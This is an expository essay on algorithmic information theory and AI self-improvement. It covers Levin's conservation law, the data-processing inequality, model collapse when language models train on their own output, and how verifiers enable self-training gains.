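
Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, ask whether a system can keep producing something new, rather than whether a score can keep rising. They model an intelligent system as a series of formal systems, each able to settle some question that its predecessor could not. They do not require each system to be more complex than the last, since a successor may summarise the same material more compactly. They focus on the complexity of the whole history, meaning the list of all the systems so far.

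Their key assumption is that each new system adds irreducible information. Given the entire history up to generation n, describing the next system must take at least a constant c bits more than a correction term proportional to log n. The complexity of the history then grows by at least c bits per generation. But if the rules and the starting state are fixed and nothing comes in from outside, the history has a complexity of at most

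K(rules and starting state) + 2 log₂ n + a constant,

because a program can replay it from the start. (The term 2 log₂ n is a simpler and slightly more wasteful way of writing n.) With c equal to one bit, a billion generations must add a billion bits, while the fixed system can add only about 60 plus a constant. So no fixed system without external input satisfies the assumption. The conclusion survives a weaker assumption under which long runs of generations add nothing new, provided that the history eventually outgrows the logarithm.

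The proof applies the replay argument from Mahoney's bound to the whole sequence of programs instead of only the last one. The conclusion matters for self-improvement only if improvement requires this kind of novelty, and Mahoney's number-printing programs improve forever without it. A program can also satisfy the novelty assumption without ever improving, for example by receiving a hundred coin flips per generation and storing them in a comment.

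The separate condition that each system settle a new question would exclude the coin flips, but meeting it does not require irreducible information either. A short program can start from a sound formal system and repeatedly add the statement that the current system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so each step settles something the previous system could not. The series is still computable from its starting point, so the systems' complexity grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

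Hegelich and colleagues conclude that at least one of four things must change over time: the system's language, its rules, its description of itself, or the external information available to it. But if the original program computes the changes to the first three, a fixed program can replay them as part of the system's history. Lu's simulation works for the same reason. Of the four, therefore, only external information can take the system past the bound.

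The authors accept that connecting a finite number of fixed agents does not help, because the group is also a fixed system. They propose adding an unlimited shared memory. This prevents the group from running out of states and repeating itself, but if the agents compute all of the memory's contents from a fixed start, those contents add at most logarithmic complexity. In the authors' fuller account, the agents attend to different signals from their environment and pass on what they find, and those signals are external input.

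## Why computation alone adds no information about the world

Coin flips and weather data can raise a program's Kolmogorov complexity equally, but only the weather data help it predict the weather. The non-increase bound does not capture this difference. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a theorem that does, by limiting how much information a program can gain about any particular thing without external input.

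### A coin in another room

Suppose someone flips a coin in another room and tells nobody how it landed. An existing program can write two successors, one that stores "heads" and one that stores "tails", and one of them will be right. But the program would have run the same way if the coin had landed on the other side, so no computation it runs can determine which successor is right. More computing power does not help, because the extra steps don't depend on the coin either.

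A single flip is too small for the theory to be useful, because the theory's constants exceed one bit and a guess is right half the time. Suppose the person flips the coin a million times and writes the results down as a string y. A successor that guesses every flip will be right about 500,000 times. If it were right 600,000 times, someone who had the guesses could describe y by listing which 400,000 of them are wrong, which takes about 971,000 bits instead of a million. The guesses would therefore contain about 29,000 bits of information about y. The chance of this happening by luck is about 2⁻²⁹⁰⁰⁰.

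### Information that one string holds about another

Mutual algorithmic information, I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), measures such connections in general as the number of bits saved by describing x and y together instead of separately. Let x be a million coin flips, and let y be the second half of x followed by 500,000 new flips. Each string takes about a million bits to describe, but the pair takes only about 1.5 million because the shared half is described once. So I(x:y) is about 500,000 bits. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, interprets I(x:y) as a "deficiency of independence", since it is close to zero when the two strings look as if they arose separately.

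A string can be very complex and still hold little information about the thing it describes. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) quote Kolmogorov's example of a map. The map contains a good deal of information about a region, but the fine structure of its paper and ink has no relation to the fine structure of the ground.

Two copies of the first million digits of π have almost no mutual information. The digits have a complexity of at most a few hundred bits, because a short program can compute them, and two strings cannot share more information than either contains. Vereshchagin gives the corresponding result for programs that print forever. If a program p computes an infinite sequence, that sequence holds at most K(p) bits, up to a constant, of information about any other sequence. A 10,000-bit program could therefore print enough to fill every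 disk in the world, but its output would hold at most about 10,000 bits of information about the weather.

Kolmogorov's 1965 definition instead subtracted from K(y) the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input. The two definitions differ only by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the complexities, but Levin's law fails for the older one. *Forbidden Information* points out that it can fail even when the processing only cuts x in half. The difference arises because the shortest program for x gives both x and its own length, K(x), which no general method can compute from x. Levin (1974), in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)*, replaced the definition with one that obeys the law. Vereshchagin notes that the 1974 paper gave no proofs for infinite sequences, and supplied the first published proof of the randomised version in 2019.

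### Levin's law

Let f be any procedure that a program can carry out on a string. Then for all x and y on which f halts,

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that depends on none of the three. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, prove the law in this form. As in the non-increase bound, the term K(f) allows for information in the procedure's own code. Apart from that, processing x cannot make it any more informative about y. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) puts the idea in a joke: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

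The proof needs only a few lines once we have one difficult fact. Write z for f(x).

1. One way to describe x, y and z together is to describe z, then add the bits that lead from z to x, and then add the bits that lead from z to y. The additions take K(x,z) − K(z) and K(y,z) − K(z) bits. So K(x,y,z) ≤ K(x,z) + K(y,z) − K(z) + c.
2. A description of all three strings is also a description of x and y, so K(x,y) ≤ K(x,y,z) + c.
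3. A program can compute z from x by running f, so K(x,z) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

Together these give K(x,y) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + K(y,z) − K(z) + c. Adding K(y) to both sides and rearranging gives the law. The difficult part is the fact used in step 1, that the additions take exactly the stated numbers of bits, up to a constant. Gács proved it in 1974. With Kolmogorov's older definition, the error would be logarithmic and could exceed the mutual information being measured.

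For a self-improving program, x is the text of the parent P1, and f is again the procedure that runs a text and returns what it prints. So

I(P2:y) ≤ I(P1:y) + c

for every y. Here y may be anything at all, including the million coin flips. If P1 has almost no information about the flips, neither has P2.

After n generations, the allowance grows by the length of a description of n, as in Mahoney's model. For a billion generations, that is about 40 bits. These bits contain information about y only if n is related to y, for example if an engineer who has seen the results in the other room decides when to stop the line.

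The law assumes that f halts. Vereshchagin describes a machine that receives a number n, runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, and outputs each result as it arrives. Only finitely many of these programs halt, so the output eventually stops growing, though the machine keeps running. By then the output lists every string of complexity up to n, and such a list has complexity at least about n. The machine and n together take only about log n bits to describe, so the final output contains far more information than the machine started with. However, no general method shows when the list is complete, so a successor cannot be sure it has waited long enough to read it. Specifying a late enough moment would itself take about n bits.

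### Random bits as input

Random bits raise K, but a second form of Levin's law limits how much information they can add about a given y. If a program that already has x adds a random string r, the chance that the pair (x,r) holds over k bits more information about y than x did is at most about 2⁻ᵏ, times a constant. This follows from Levin's 1984 proof that an average of 2 to the power of the gain cannot exceed a constant.

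Random coin flips are unlikely to provide much information about a fixed string y. Let r be a string of n flips. If r holds k bits of information about y, then someone who has y can describe r in about n − k bits. There are only about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions of that length and 2ⁿ possible results of the flips, so at most roughly one result in 2ᵏ holds that much information about y.

A program that writes a million coin flips into its successor therefore has about one chance in a million of adding more than 20 bits about tomorrow's weather, up to the constant. For 100 bits the chance is about 10⁻³⁰. The same figures hold for any other y chosen independently of the flips. Independence is necessary because the flips contain a million bits about their own record, and someone who chooses y after seeing them can always find a match.

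Selection is different. If something with access to y keeps the best of a billion random drafts, its choice is external input and can add about 30 bits about y. (The "law of conservation of information" that William Dembski uses in arguments against Darwinian evolution is a different statement from Levin's.)

### The data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality is an older law of the same kind, from the information theory that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. It concerns mutual information, the average amount by which learning one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. A random variable is a quantity that takes its values with certain probabilities. Suppose a door is open half the time, and a sensor reports whether it is open but is wrong one time in ten. The mutual information between a reading and the state of the door is about 0.53 bits. Under the inequality,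 no software that processes only that reading can raise this figure, but adding a second sensor whose errors are independent of the first one's raises it to about 0.74 bits.

In symbols, I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y)) for any function T. Here X is the state of the door, Y the reading and T the software. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the proof is easy because Shannon's quantity depends only on probabilities. If T only renames the possible readings, the probabilities stay the same, and if T merges several readings into one, information can be lost but not gained. This explanation does not carry over to Levin's law, because I(x:y) depends on the individual strings.

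The two laws agree on average. If a program of complexity K(p) can compute the joint probabilities of X and Y, then the average algorithmic information between them is at most K(p) bits below the Shannon information and at most 2K(p) bits above it, up to a constant. For a single reading of the door sensor, these margins are much larger than the Shannon information itself, which is 0.53 bits. For a million separate readings, each with the door newly opened or closed at random, the total is about 531,000 bits and the margins are negligible.

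Shannon's law requires probabilities for everything the program might contain and every way the world might have turned out. In an argument about one particular program, there may be no sensible way to assign them. Kolmogorov similarly said, in a passage quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi, that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams but that it is unclear how to apply them to a novel. Levin's law applies to one program and one world. Its drawbacks are the constant and the lack of a general method for computing the quantities involved. Arguments about language models trained on their own output have used Shannon's version, where the random choices made in training and sampling supply at least some of the probabilities.

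### A day of data

The logarithmic term for the number of generations is tiny compared with what even a slow connection can supply. A billion generations of self-rewriting can add at most 40 bits, apart from the constant. A feed of one megabit per second can deliver that many in 40 microseconds and up to 86.4 billion bits in a day.

The gain can be smaller than this maximum, because the feed helps with y only as far as it has mutual information with y. A camera that points at a blank wall all day produces a large file with low complexity. The successor also has to store what it learns, which takes about 10.8 gigabytes if it keeps all 86.4 billion bits and they do not compress.

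Some recent arguments stretch the need for input into a stronger claim. Liu (2025), in *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols acquire meaning and treats understanding as data compression. A "world" is a string, and a program understands it if it can be described much more briefly with the program's help. For any program, Liu constructs an adversarial world that the program does not help to compress at all. Liu argues that to adapt, the program would have to take in that world's regularities from outside, through observation or learning.

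The program needs input to learn about Liu's adversarial world, but the example shows less than Liu infers. If a world cannot be compressed with the program's help, it cannot be compressed without that help either, because one can always ignore the program. The adversarial world is therefore a random string with no regularities, and all anyone can do with it is store a copy. A world that follows a short law is a better test. There the program may need only a few observations to tell the right law from the alternatives, and the rest of the work is computation. Liu also contrasts running a program's code with updating the program, and counts learning as updating. But a fixed learning program does both at once, since it updates its stored model by running its code on the data it receives.

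### Whether input helps with mathematics

Outside data might help settle mathematical questions, even though mathematical facts do not depend on how a coin lands, because random bits make some tasks easy that no program can perform alone. For example, no program can print, for every n, a string of n bits whose complexity is at least n/2, but coin flips produce one almost every time. Kurt Gödel proved that no program can list axioms that consistently settle every question of arithmetic, but he hoped that mathematicians could settle each question by continually recognising new axioms as true from the meaning of the basic concepts. His theorem leaves this possibility open because it applies only to mechanical procedures.

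Levin's *Forbidden Information* (2013) addresses that gap. A consistent completion of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, would answer every arithmetical question without contradicting itself. There are many such completions, so one could hope to find one by chance. Levin mentions an artificial theory for which this works. No program can list axioms that complete it, but picking one axiom at random from each pair in a suitable list gives a consistent completion with 99 percent probability.

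Arithmetic is different, because every consistent completion of it contains a large amount of information about a particular kind of number. The best-known example is Ω, the probability that a program halts if coin flips choose its bits. A program of m bits that halts contributes 2⁻ᵐ to Ω. As Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, anyone who knows the first 10,000 bits of Ω can decide whether any program shorter than that ever halts. They run all programs in turns and add up the contributions of those that have halted, until the sum reaches the value given by the known bits. If another program shorter than 10,000 bits halted after that, its contribution would push the sum above Ω, so every such program still running will run forever.

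Knowing Ω would help settle open problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can search for a counterexample, and the conjecture is true exactly if that program never halts. A few thousand bits of Ω would therefore be enough to settle it, given enough computing time.

In *Forbidden Information*, Levin assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and proves that any set of answers that consistently settles every question of up to n bits has at least n bits of mutual information with an initial stretch of Ω, less a very small correction. Random bits hold n bits of information about a fixed string with a probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ, so a program that flips coins has almost no chance of producing such answers. For questions of up to 100 bits, the chance is around 10⁻³⁰, apart from a small correction factor.

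Andrei Muchnik and Laurent Bienvenu pointed out to Levin that some completions are almost no help in computing the bits of Ω. Levin explains that extracting the information in a completion also requires knowing the completion's complexity, which nobody can compute from the completion itself.

### Information from physical processes

The theorem covers computation and chance, but a physical process might be neither. To cover such processes, Levin proposed the Independence Postulate. If an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions, such as an internet address, can locate a sequence Y in the physical world, then under the postulate their mutual information I(X:Y) is less than k + n + c, for a small constant c. In the 1984 paper's example, Y is a library of all mathematical publications, and X is the set of all true arithmetical assertions of fewer than 10¹⁰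 symbols. Both are enormous, but a few words can specify either, so by the postulate they have almost no mutual information.

*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) separates the mathematical part of Levin's argument from the philosophical part, which extends it from algorithms to physical means of any kind. Levin accepts that nobody can prove the postulate, and compares it with the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. He argues inductively that scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones that are deterministic or random. Neither kind, nor any combination of the two, can increase information about a target. A process that produced mathematical information would therefore have to contain an elementary source with no further explanation. Quantum mechanics handles probabilities differently, but Levin doubts that any new physical theory will include such a source.

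Critics have still found a difficulty in quantum mechanics. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) applies the postulate to Ω. The first m bits of Ω take only about log m bits to define, and they contain nearly m bits of information about themselves. So, by the postulate, nobody could find them at any physical address much shorter than m bits. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) argues that if someone measures the spins of a million electrons, the record in some branch will match a long initial stretch of Ω. In that branch, a short address such as "the file on this desk" is enough to find it.

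If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, the objection does count against the postulate as Levin worded it. But it offers little help to a program meant to learn arithmetic. For a stretch of a million bits, only one branch in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ has the right record, and the people in it cannot tell that it is right, just as a program that lists all strings cannot tell which of them answers a question. The limit on what chance can be expected to supply still holds.

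A connection to the world therefore gives a program little advantage over a program without one on questions that the accepted axioms leave open. The same limit applies to human mathematicians, since their publications are physical sequences too. A program can receive a new axiom from a mathematician, but if Levin is right, mathematicians don't have an unlimited supply of axioms that are guaranteed to be correct.

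### Consequences of what a program already has

Under Levin's law, a closed program can still work out what follows from the information it has. Astronomers can compute an eclipse centuries ahead from the present positions and motions of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. If a program has these data and the law of gravity, the table of eclipses it prints holds no more information about the future sky than its data did, up to a constant. But the program could not have answered a question about the next eclipse until it ran the computation. It cannot work out how the coin in the other room landed, because nothing in its data determines the result.

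A program can need an enormous amount of computation to use information it already has. Suppose that a closed program contains a gigabyte of English text, encrypted with a 128-bit key that it does not have. The program could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and keep the one that turns the file into English. Because this short procedure recovers the text, the encrypted file already holds essentially all the information in it. If the program writes a successor that finds a weakness in the cipher and reads the file in an hour, the gain in mutual information is at most a constant. Gács gives an extreme case. A string x together with the number K(x) contains the same information as the shortest program for x, but finding a program that short might take about 2 to the power of K(x) times as many steps as running it.

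Computation can produce valuable results that contain little new Kolmogorov information, and mathematics consists largely of such results. Levin acknowledges in *Forbidden Information* that "Kolmogorov information is not the only desirable commodity". A short program can list every theorem of Peano arithmetic by going through all possible proofs in order. If a provable statement takes 1,000 bits to write down, then "the first proof of this statement" fully describes one of its proofs, so that proof has a complexity of at most about 1,000 bits plus a constant, even if it fills 500 pages. A program with no input beyond the axioms can find that proof if it has enough time, and mathematicians who had been looking for it for a century would learn something from reading it.

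## Language models trained on their own output

Recent versions of the argument mostly concern language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. A trained model can write text, and its developers can train the next model on that text. If no other information enters this process, the data-processing inequality and Levin's law both apply, so later models can hold essentially no more information about the world than the first one did, and they usually hold less.

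Training adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode each token of the training text when tokens the model gives higher probability get shorter codes. If an older model generated that text, the cross-entropy is lowest when the new model gives every possible text the same probability as the older model does. With unlimited text and flawless training, the new model would therefore reproduce the older model's output probabilities, including those of its mistakes. If the older model gives the wrong date for a battle 8 percent of the time, the new one would too.

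### How the copies drift

Real training uses a finite amount of text, so a successor never copies its predecessor exactly. Suppose 30 percent of the sentences a model writes are questions, and its successor learns from 1,000 of its sentences. By chance, 31 or 28 percent of that sample may be questions. The successor learns that share, and the next sample varies around it. Over many such lines of models, the average share of questions would stay at 30 percent, but the share in each line would drift until it reached 0 or 100 percent and then stay there. Each line has a 30 percent chance of ending up writing only questions.

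Zenil and colleagues calculate how fast diversity disappears in this idealised loop, measuring it as the probability that two randomly chosen items are of different kinds. On average, each generation multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of samples. Half of it is gone after about 700 generations with 1,000 samples, or about 700,000 generations with a million. Rare items disappear much sooner. A phrase that appears in one sentence in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences, and a successor that only copies frequencies will then never write it.

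### Adding outside data

Data from outside the loop pull the models back. Let P be the distribution of real text and Qₜ the distribution of the model in round t. If a share αₜ of the training text comes from P, the rest comes from the model, and training is otherwise perfect, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Subtracting P from both sides gives Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P), so each round multiplies the error by 1 − αₜ. The fraction of the initial error that remains after n rounds is

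(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) ⋯ (1 − αₙ₋₁).

Suppose 20 percent of the sentences in real text are questions, but 30 percent of the first model's sentences are, an error of 10 percentage points. The table gives the remaining error under four schedules.

| Share of outside data in successive rounds | After 10 rounds | After 99 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
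| 10 percent every time | 3.5 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on | 5.5 | 5.05 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, but the error is permanent in only one of the rows. If every share is below 1, the error disappears exactly when the sum of the shares grows without limit. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 0.65.

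The table leaves out sampling noise. If every round uses the same number of samples, each round adds a new random error of about the same size. A share of outside data that shrinks to zero then eventually becomes too small to correct these errors, so the models drift even under the third schedule. Increasing the number of samples quickly enough from round to round can prevent this drift.

### Experiments on model collapse

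Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In what they called model collapse, successive models first lose the rare parts of the original distribution and later resemble it very little. In their main experiment, they trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia text. The model then predicted the next 64 tokens for every 64-token passage, and these predictions became the training text for the next generation.

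Over successive generations of models trained on their predecessors' output, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With a random tenth of the original data kept in each generation, performance fell only slightly. The text-generation method probably made the decline worse, because it searched for highly likely continuations and so tended to leave out unusual ones.

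In that first setup, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding new text to all the earlier text. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories. The error on test stories rose with each generation when the data were replaced, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so "real" here only means that the text came from outside the loop.

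A simple model that fits a straight line to noisy points illustrates the difference between replacing and accumulating data. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much error as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. An intermediate method discards the old data but generates a larger set each time, and its total error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, slowly but without limit.

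Accumulation adds no new information about the world, since the original stories were there from the start and count as part of the starting program in the non-increase bound. The experiment therefore shows that a closed loop can avoid getting worse by keeping its original data, and the modest improvements in some runs do not conflict with Levin's law. The first model made only one pass through the stories, so it probably had not learned everything they contained.

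Fresh outside data can keep a model improving even when it also trains on its own output. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop that resembles the internet, where each round adds new real data and new output from the latest model, and nothing is thrown away. Suppose a fraction α of each new batch is real, and the learner's error would shrink like n⁻ᵖ if it trained on n clean samples. They prove that the error after t rounds shrinks like t⁻ᵖ or t⁻ᵅ, whichever is slower, with an extra logarithmic factor when the two are equal.

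The second rate follows from the product formula. After t rounds, a new batch makes up about 1/t of the accumulated data, so the real data in that batch make up about α/t, and the product of the factors 1 − α/t falls like t⁻ᵅ. The models therefore approach the true distribution with any positive share of real data, but very slowly if the share is small. When this share limits the rate, halving the error takes four times as many rounds if real data make up half of each batch, and about 1,000 times as many if they make up a tenth.

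In their language experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on about a million tokens per round. With no real text, the model's output lost nearly all its variety and its perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text rose steadily. With 10 percent real text, the output stayed varied and the perplexity kept falling. The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test it directly, because the theorem's assumptions don't cover cross-entropy training. Wang and colleagues also show that if the real data have the same bias in every round, the models converge on the biased distribution.

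### A strong claim and its revision

Zenil and colleagues used model collapse to argue against an intelligence explosion. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, they argued that a system can become autonomous only if αₜ falls towards zero, and that its models must then drift away from reality. Several models learning from each other's output would converge on a shared error. They concluded that recursive self-training would end in an "implosion" of knowledge, and that outside data were "not a temporary bootstrap but a permanent necessity".

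The revised version, which had appeared by September, withdraws two of these claims. One was that, as a general law, models collapse when the share of outside data tends to zero. Zenil and colleagues now say the outcome depends on the total corrective influence over time, the sample sizes and whether old data are kept, as the table and the accumulation experiments suggest. *Position* (2025), a paper on the collapse literature, had already pointed out that keeping the share of real data above zero is sufficient but not necessary to avoid collapse.

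The other claim was that a learner could escape the data-processing inequality by searching for short programs that explain its data. The first version treated the preference for short programs as outside information. But that preference can be written in a few lines of code, so by Levin's law it can add at most that much information. The revision describes program search as a way to find what the data already imply, without violating the conservation laws.

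In their revised paper, Zenil and colleagues no longer equate autonomy with collapse. They argue that a model that learns only to imitate its own output cannot tell a better version from a worse one, so sustained improvement also requires a test whose result does not depend on the model's own judgment. They say a system would refute this thesis if it kept making verified discoveries across changing fields while training only on its own distribution, without any independent test or its equivalent. The thesis does not directly cover two leading systems, Fable and Astra, because the paper describes them as "no longer purely statistical".

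One experiment tested the thesis on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. For each rule, a program started with eight bits of the sequence, added one bit in each of 14 rounds, and then predicted 64 further bits. In the closed loop, without external input, it added its own best guess each round. It ended with 54 percent accuracy, little better than chance, and identified one rule. When it instead received the true bit at a random position each round, accuracy reached 99 percent and it identified 42 rules. When it could request the true bit at the position where the predictions of its remaining hypotheses differed most, it identified all 48.

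The closed loop was perfectly consistent with its own evidence throughout the experiment, so consistency was no sign of improvement. However, the "verifier" in the other two loops supplied actual bits of the hidden sequence. The rules came from a set of 11,250, and singling one out takes about 13.5 bits, so the result is expected under Levin's law. The experiment provides little evidence about tests whose results the program could have computed itself.

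A companion experiment held the evidence fixed at 16 bits while the program searched through longer and longer rules. The best search method predicted 75 percent of the next 64 bits correctly, against 54 percent for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. More computation therefore improved the predictions without new data, though the search program had an advantage because its list of candidates included the right rule.

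The revised paper also includes a test of whether 26 versions of existing language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, approximate Solomonoff induction. This ideal method averages the predictions of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and no program can carry it out exactly. Such a mixture can never do much worse than a predictor to which it gives substantial weight. If a simple predictor has a tenth of the weight, the mixture can do worse than it by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, on any sequence.

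The simple predictor in the test used only how often each symbol had occurred. A mixture that gave it a tenth of the weight could trail it by at most 3.32 bits. On each model's worst sequence of 24 symbols, all 26 models trailed by more than that. The best trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36 and the worst by 128. Nothing requires a language model to give the simple predictor that much weight, however, and over 256 symbols three of the models trailed by a larger but roughly constant amount. The test bears on whether language models approximate ideal induction, but it does not measure self-improvement, because none of the models learned from its own output.

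### Verdicts that a program can compute

Tests that consist of computation are the hard case for any argument from information. A proof checker applies fixed rules to accept or reject a proof, a compiler does the same for the form of a program, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Suppose a model, its training code, a proof checker and a pseudo-random number generator form one program, which trains the model on a million of the checker's verdicts. The starting program and the number of rounds completely describe the final model, so the verdicts add almost nothing to its Kolmogorov complexity. If we don't count the checker as part of the starting program, it adds at most the length of its code, however many verdicts it gives.

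Training on examples selected by a verifier can still improve a model. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) used a model trained to solve arithmetic problems to produce 10 million new examples, 50 times as many as its original training set, and trained a new model on them. Without any checking, the new model was worse than the old one. When a perfect verifier selected examples by comparing the answers with the correct solutions, accuracy nearly doubled. An unreliable verifier could also help. On a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means perfect selection, the new model overtook the old one at about 0.6.

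Selecting answers changes what the student imitates. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five. A student trained on all its answers learns to succeed at the same rate, but a student trained only on the correct answers learns to succeed more often. The model could already produce the correct answers. The rules of arithmetic determined which ones were correct, and the verifier did the computation needed to identify them.

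In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also had the model write its own problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model must predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or work out the program. Python runs the code to check that each problem is valid and each answer is right. The model earns a reward for correct answers. For each problem it writes, it also earns one minus its success rate at solving that problem, or nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The model therefore learns to write problems that are hard but possible.

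They started from existing models that had learned from human text, but used no human-written problems or answers in this stage. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on their tests. Two versions with 7 billion parameters improved in mathematics by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although this stage trained them only on code. Comparable models trained on code problems chosen by experts gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. These gains came from a loop that was almost closed under the non-increase bound, since Python's code is tiny compared with the models' weights.

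Chen and Li (2026) analyse such a loop in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network that links related ones. One part of the system proposes new theorems by moving at random between neighbours, and another tries to prove them. Chen and Li show that if the network is well connected and the prover meets certain assumptions, the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially. By the earlier replay argument, though, the set's Kolmogorov complexity need hardly grow.

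Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov's both seem to imply that AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, learned almost nothing. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the usual measures leave something out. They propose epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate adds up, over the whole training run, how far the learner's error lies above its final level. Trivial data score low because the learner masters them at once, and random data score low because its error never improves. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, epiplexity can increase through computation. A high score does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

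The gains depend on the quality of the test. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a simple statistical model in which a human or a better model filters each round of generated data. The filter prevents collapse and at first improves the model. In the long run, however, the model converges on the verifier's judgment, and the early gains level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

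Chen and colleagues find a similar pattern in their survey. They rank tests from formal checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked tests. In one study they describe, nine language models revised translations of whole literary documents in seven language pairs. The revisions improved style and fluency but corrected the meaning much less consistently, and they moved the text towards what the revising model would have written itself.

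### What counts as external

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "external". For the non-increase bound, a proof checker inside the program supplies no external input, because the program's own code determines every verdict. Zenil and colleagues call a system closed when its own output also sets the standard for evaluating it. For them, a proof checker makes the system open, even if it runs on the same computer as the model, because the model's confidence cannot change the verdict. When Zhao and colleagues write that their system learns without external data, they mean that people did not supply its problems or answers.

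On these definitions, the results of Zhao and colleagues are consistent with the revised thesis of Zenil and colleagues, since Python provides the independent test that the thesis requires. But the thesis does not support the three-step argument from Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can contain its own checkers, receive no bits after it starts, and still improve by training on the checkers' output.

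The remaining dispute is about how many useful questions a computation can settle. In the first version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues already exempted systems whose standard of truth is a formal, executable environment, but they held that no perfect verifier exists for language, reasoning in general or the physical world. Levin's law implies that if a program's data do not determine whether a new compound damages the liver, someone has to run an experiment. Checkers already exist for mathematics and much of programming, but they test only whether a given result is correct, not whether it is important. Chen and Li report that systems that propose their own theorems tend to produce artificially complicated ones of little interest.

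## Why a general predictor must itself be complex

Step 2 of the argument, that a more capable program must be more complex, is not true in general, but a restricted form of it holds for programs that predict sequences of bits. Shane Legg first published the proof in 2006. His proof is the best available support for @atroyn's thread, which equated intelligence with prediction.

### Learning to predict

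A predictor reads the first bits of a sequence and guesses the next one. Legg requires it to halt with a guess on every finite string, including the empty one. Each sequence is infinite and computable, meaning that some program can write it out bit by bit forever. The sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest such program.

A predictor learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It may make any finite number of errors first, and nobody needs to know when the last one has happened. It may also use any amount of time and memory. For example, consider a predictor that guesses 0 at the start and then repeats the last bit it saw. On the sequence 0010111111…, it makes only three errors. It learns every sequence that eventually settles on a single bit, and no others.

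Leaving out uncomputable sequences excludes nothing that a predictor could learn under this definition. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, proves that a predictor can make finitely many errors on a sequence only if the sequence is computable, because a program can store the sequence up to the last error and then use the predictor's guesses to generate the rest. So no predictor learns, in Legg's sense, an endless series of coin flips or a weather record that contains noise at every step.

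### Short predictors for complex sequences

Complex sequences do not always need complex predictors. A sequence of a million coin flips followed by zeros forever has a complexity of about a million bits. A one-line predictor that always guesses 0 can still learn it, because it makes about 500,000 errors during the coin flips and none afterward.

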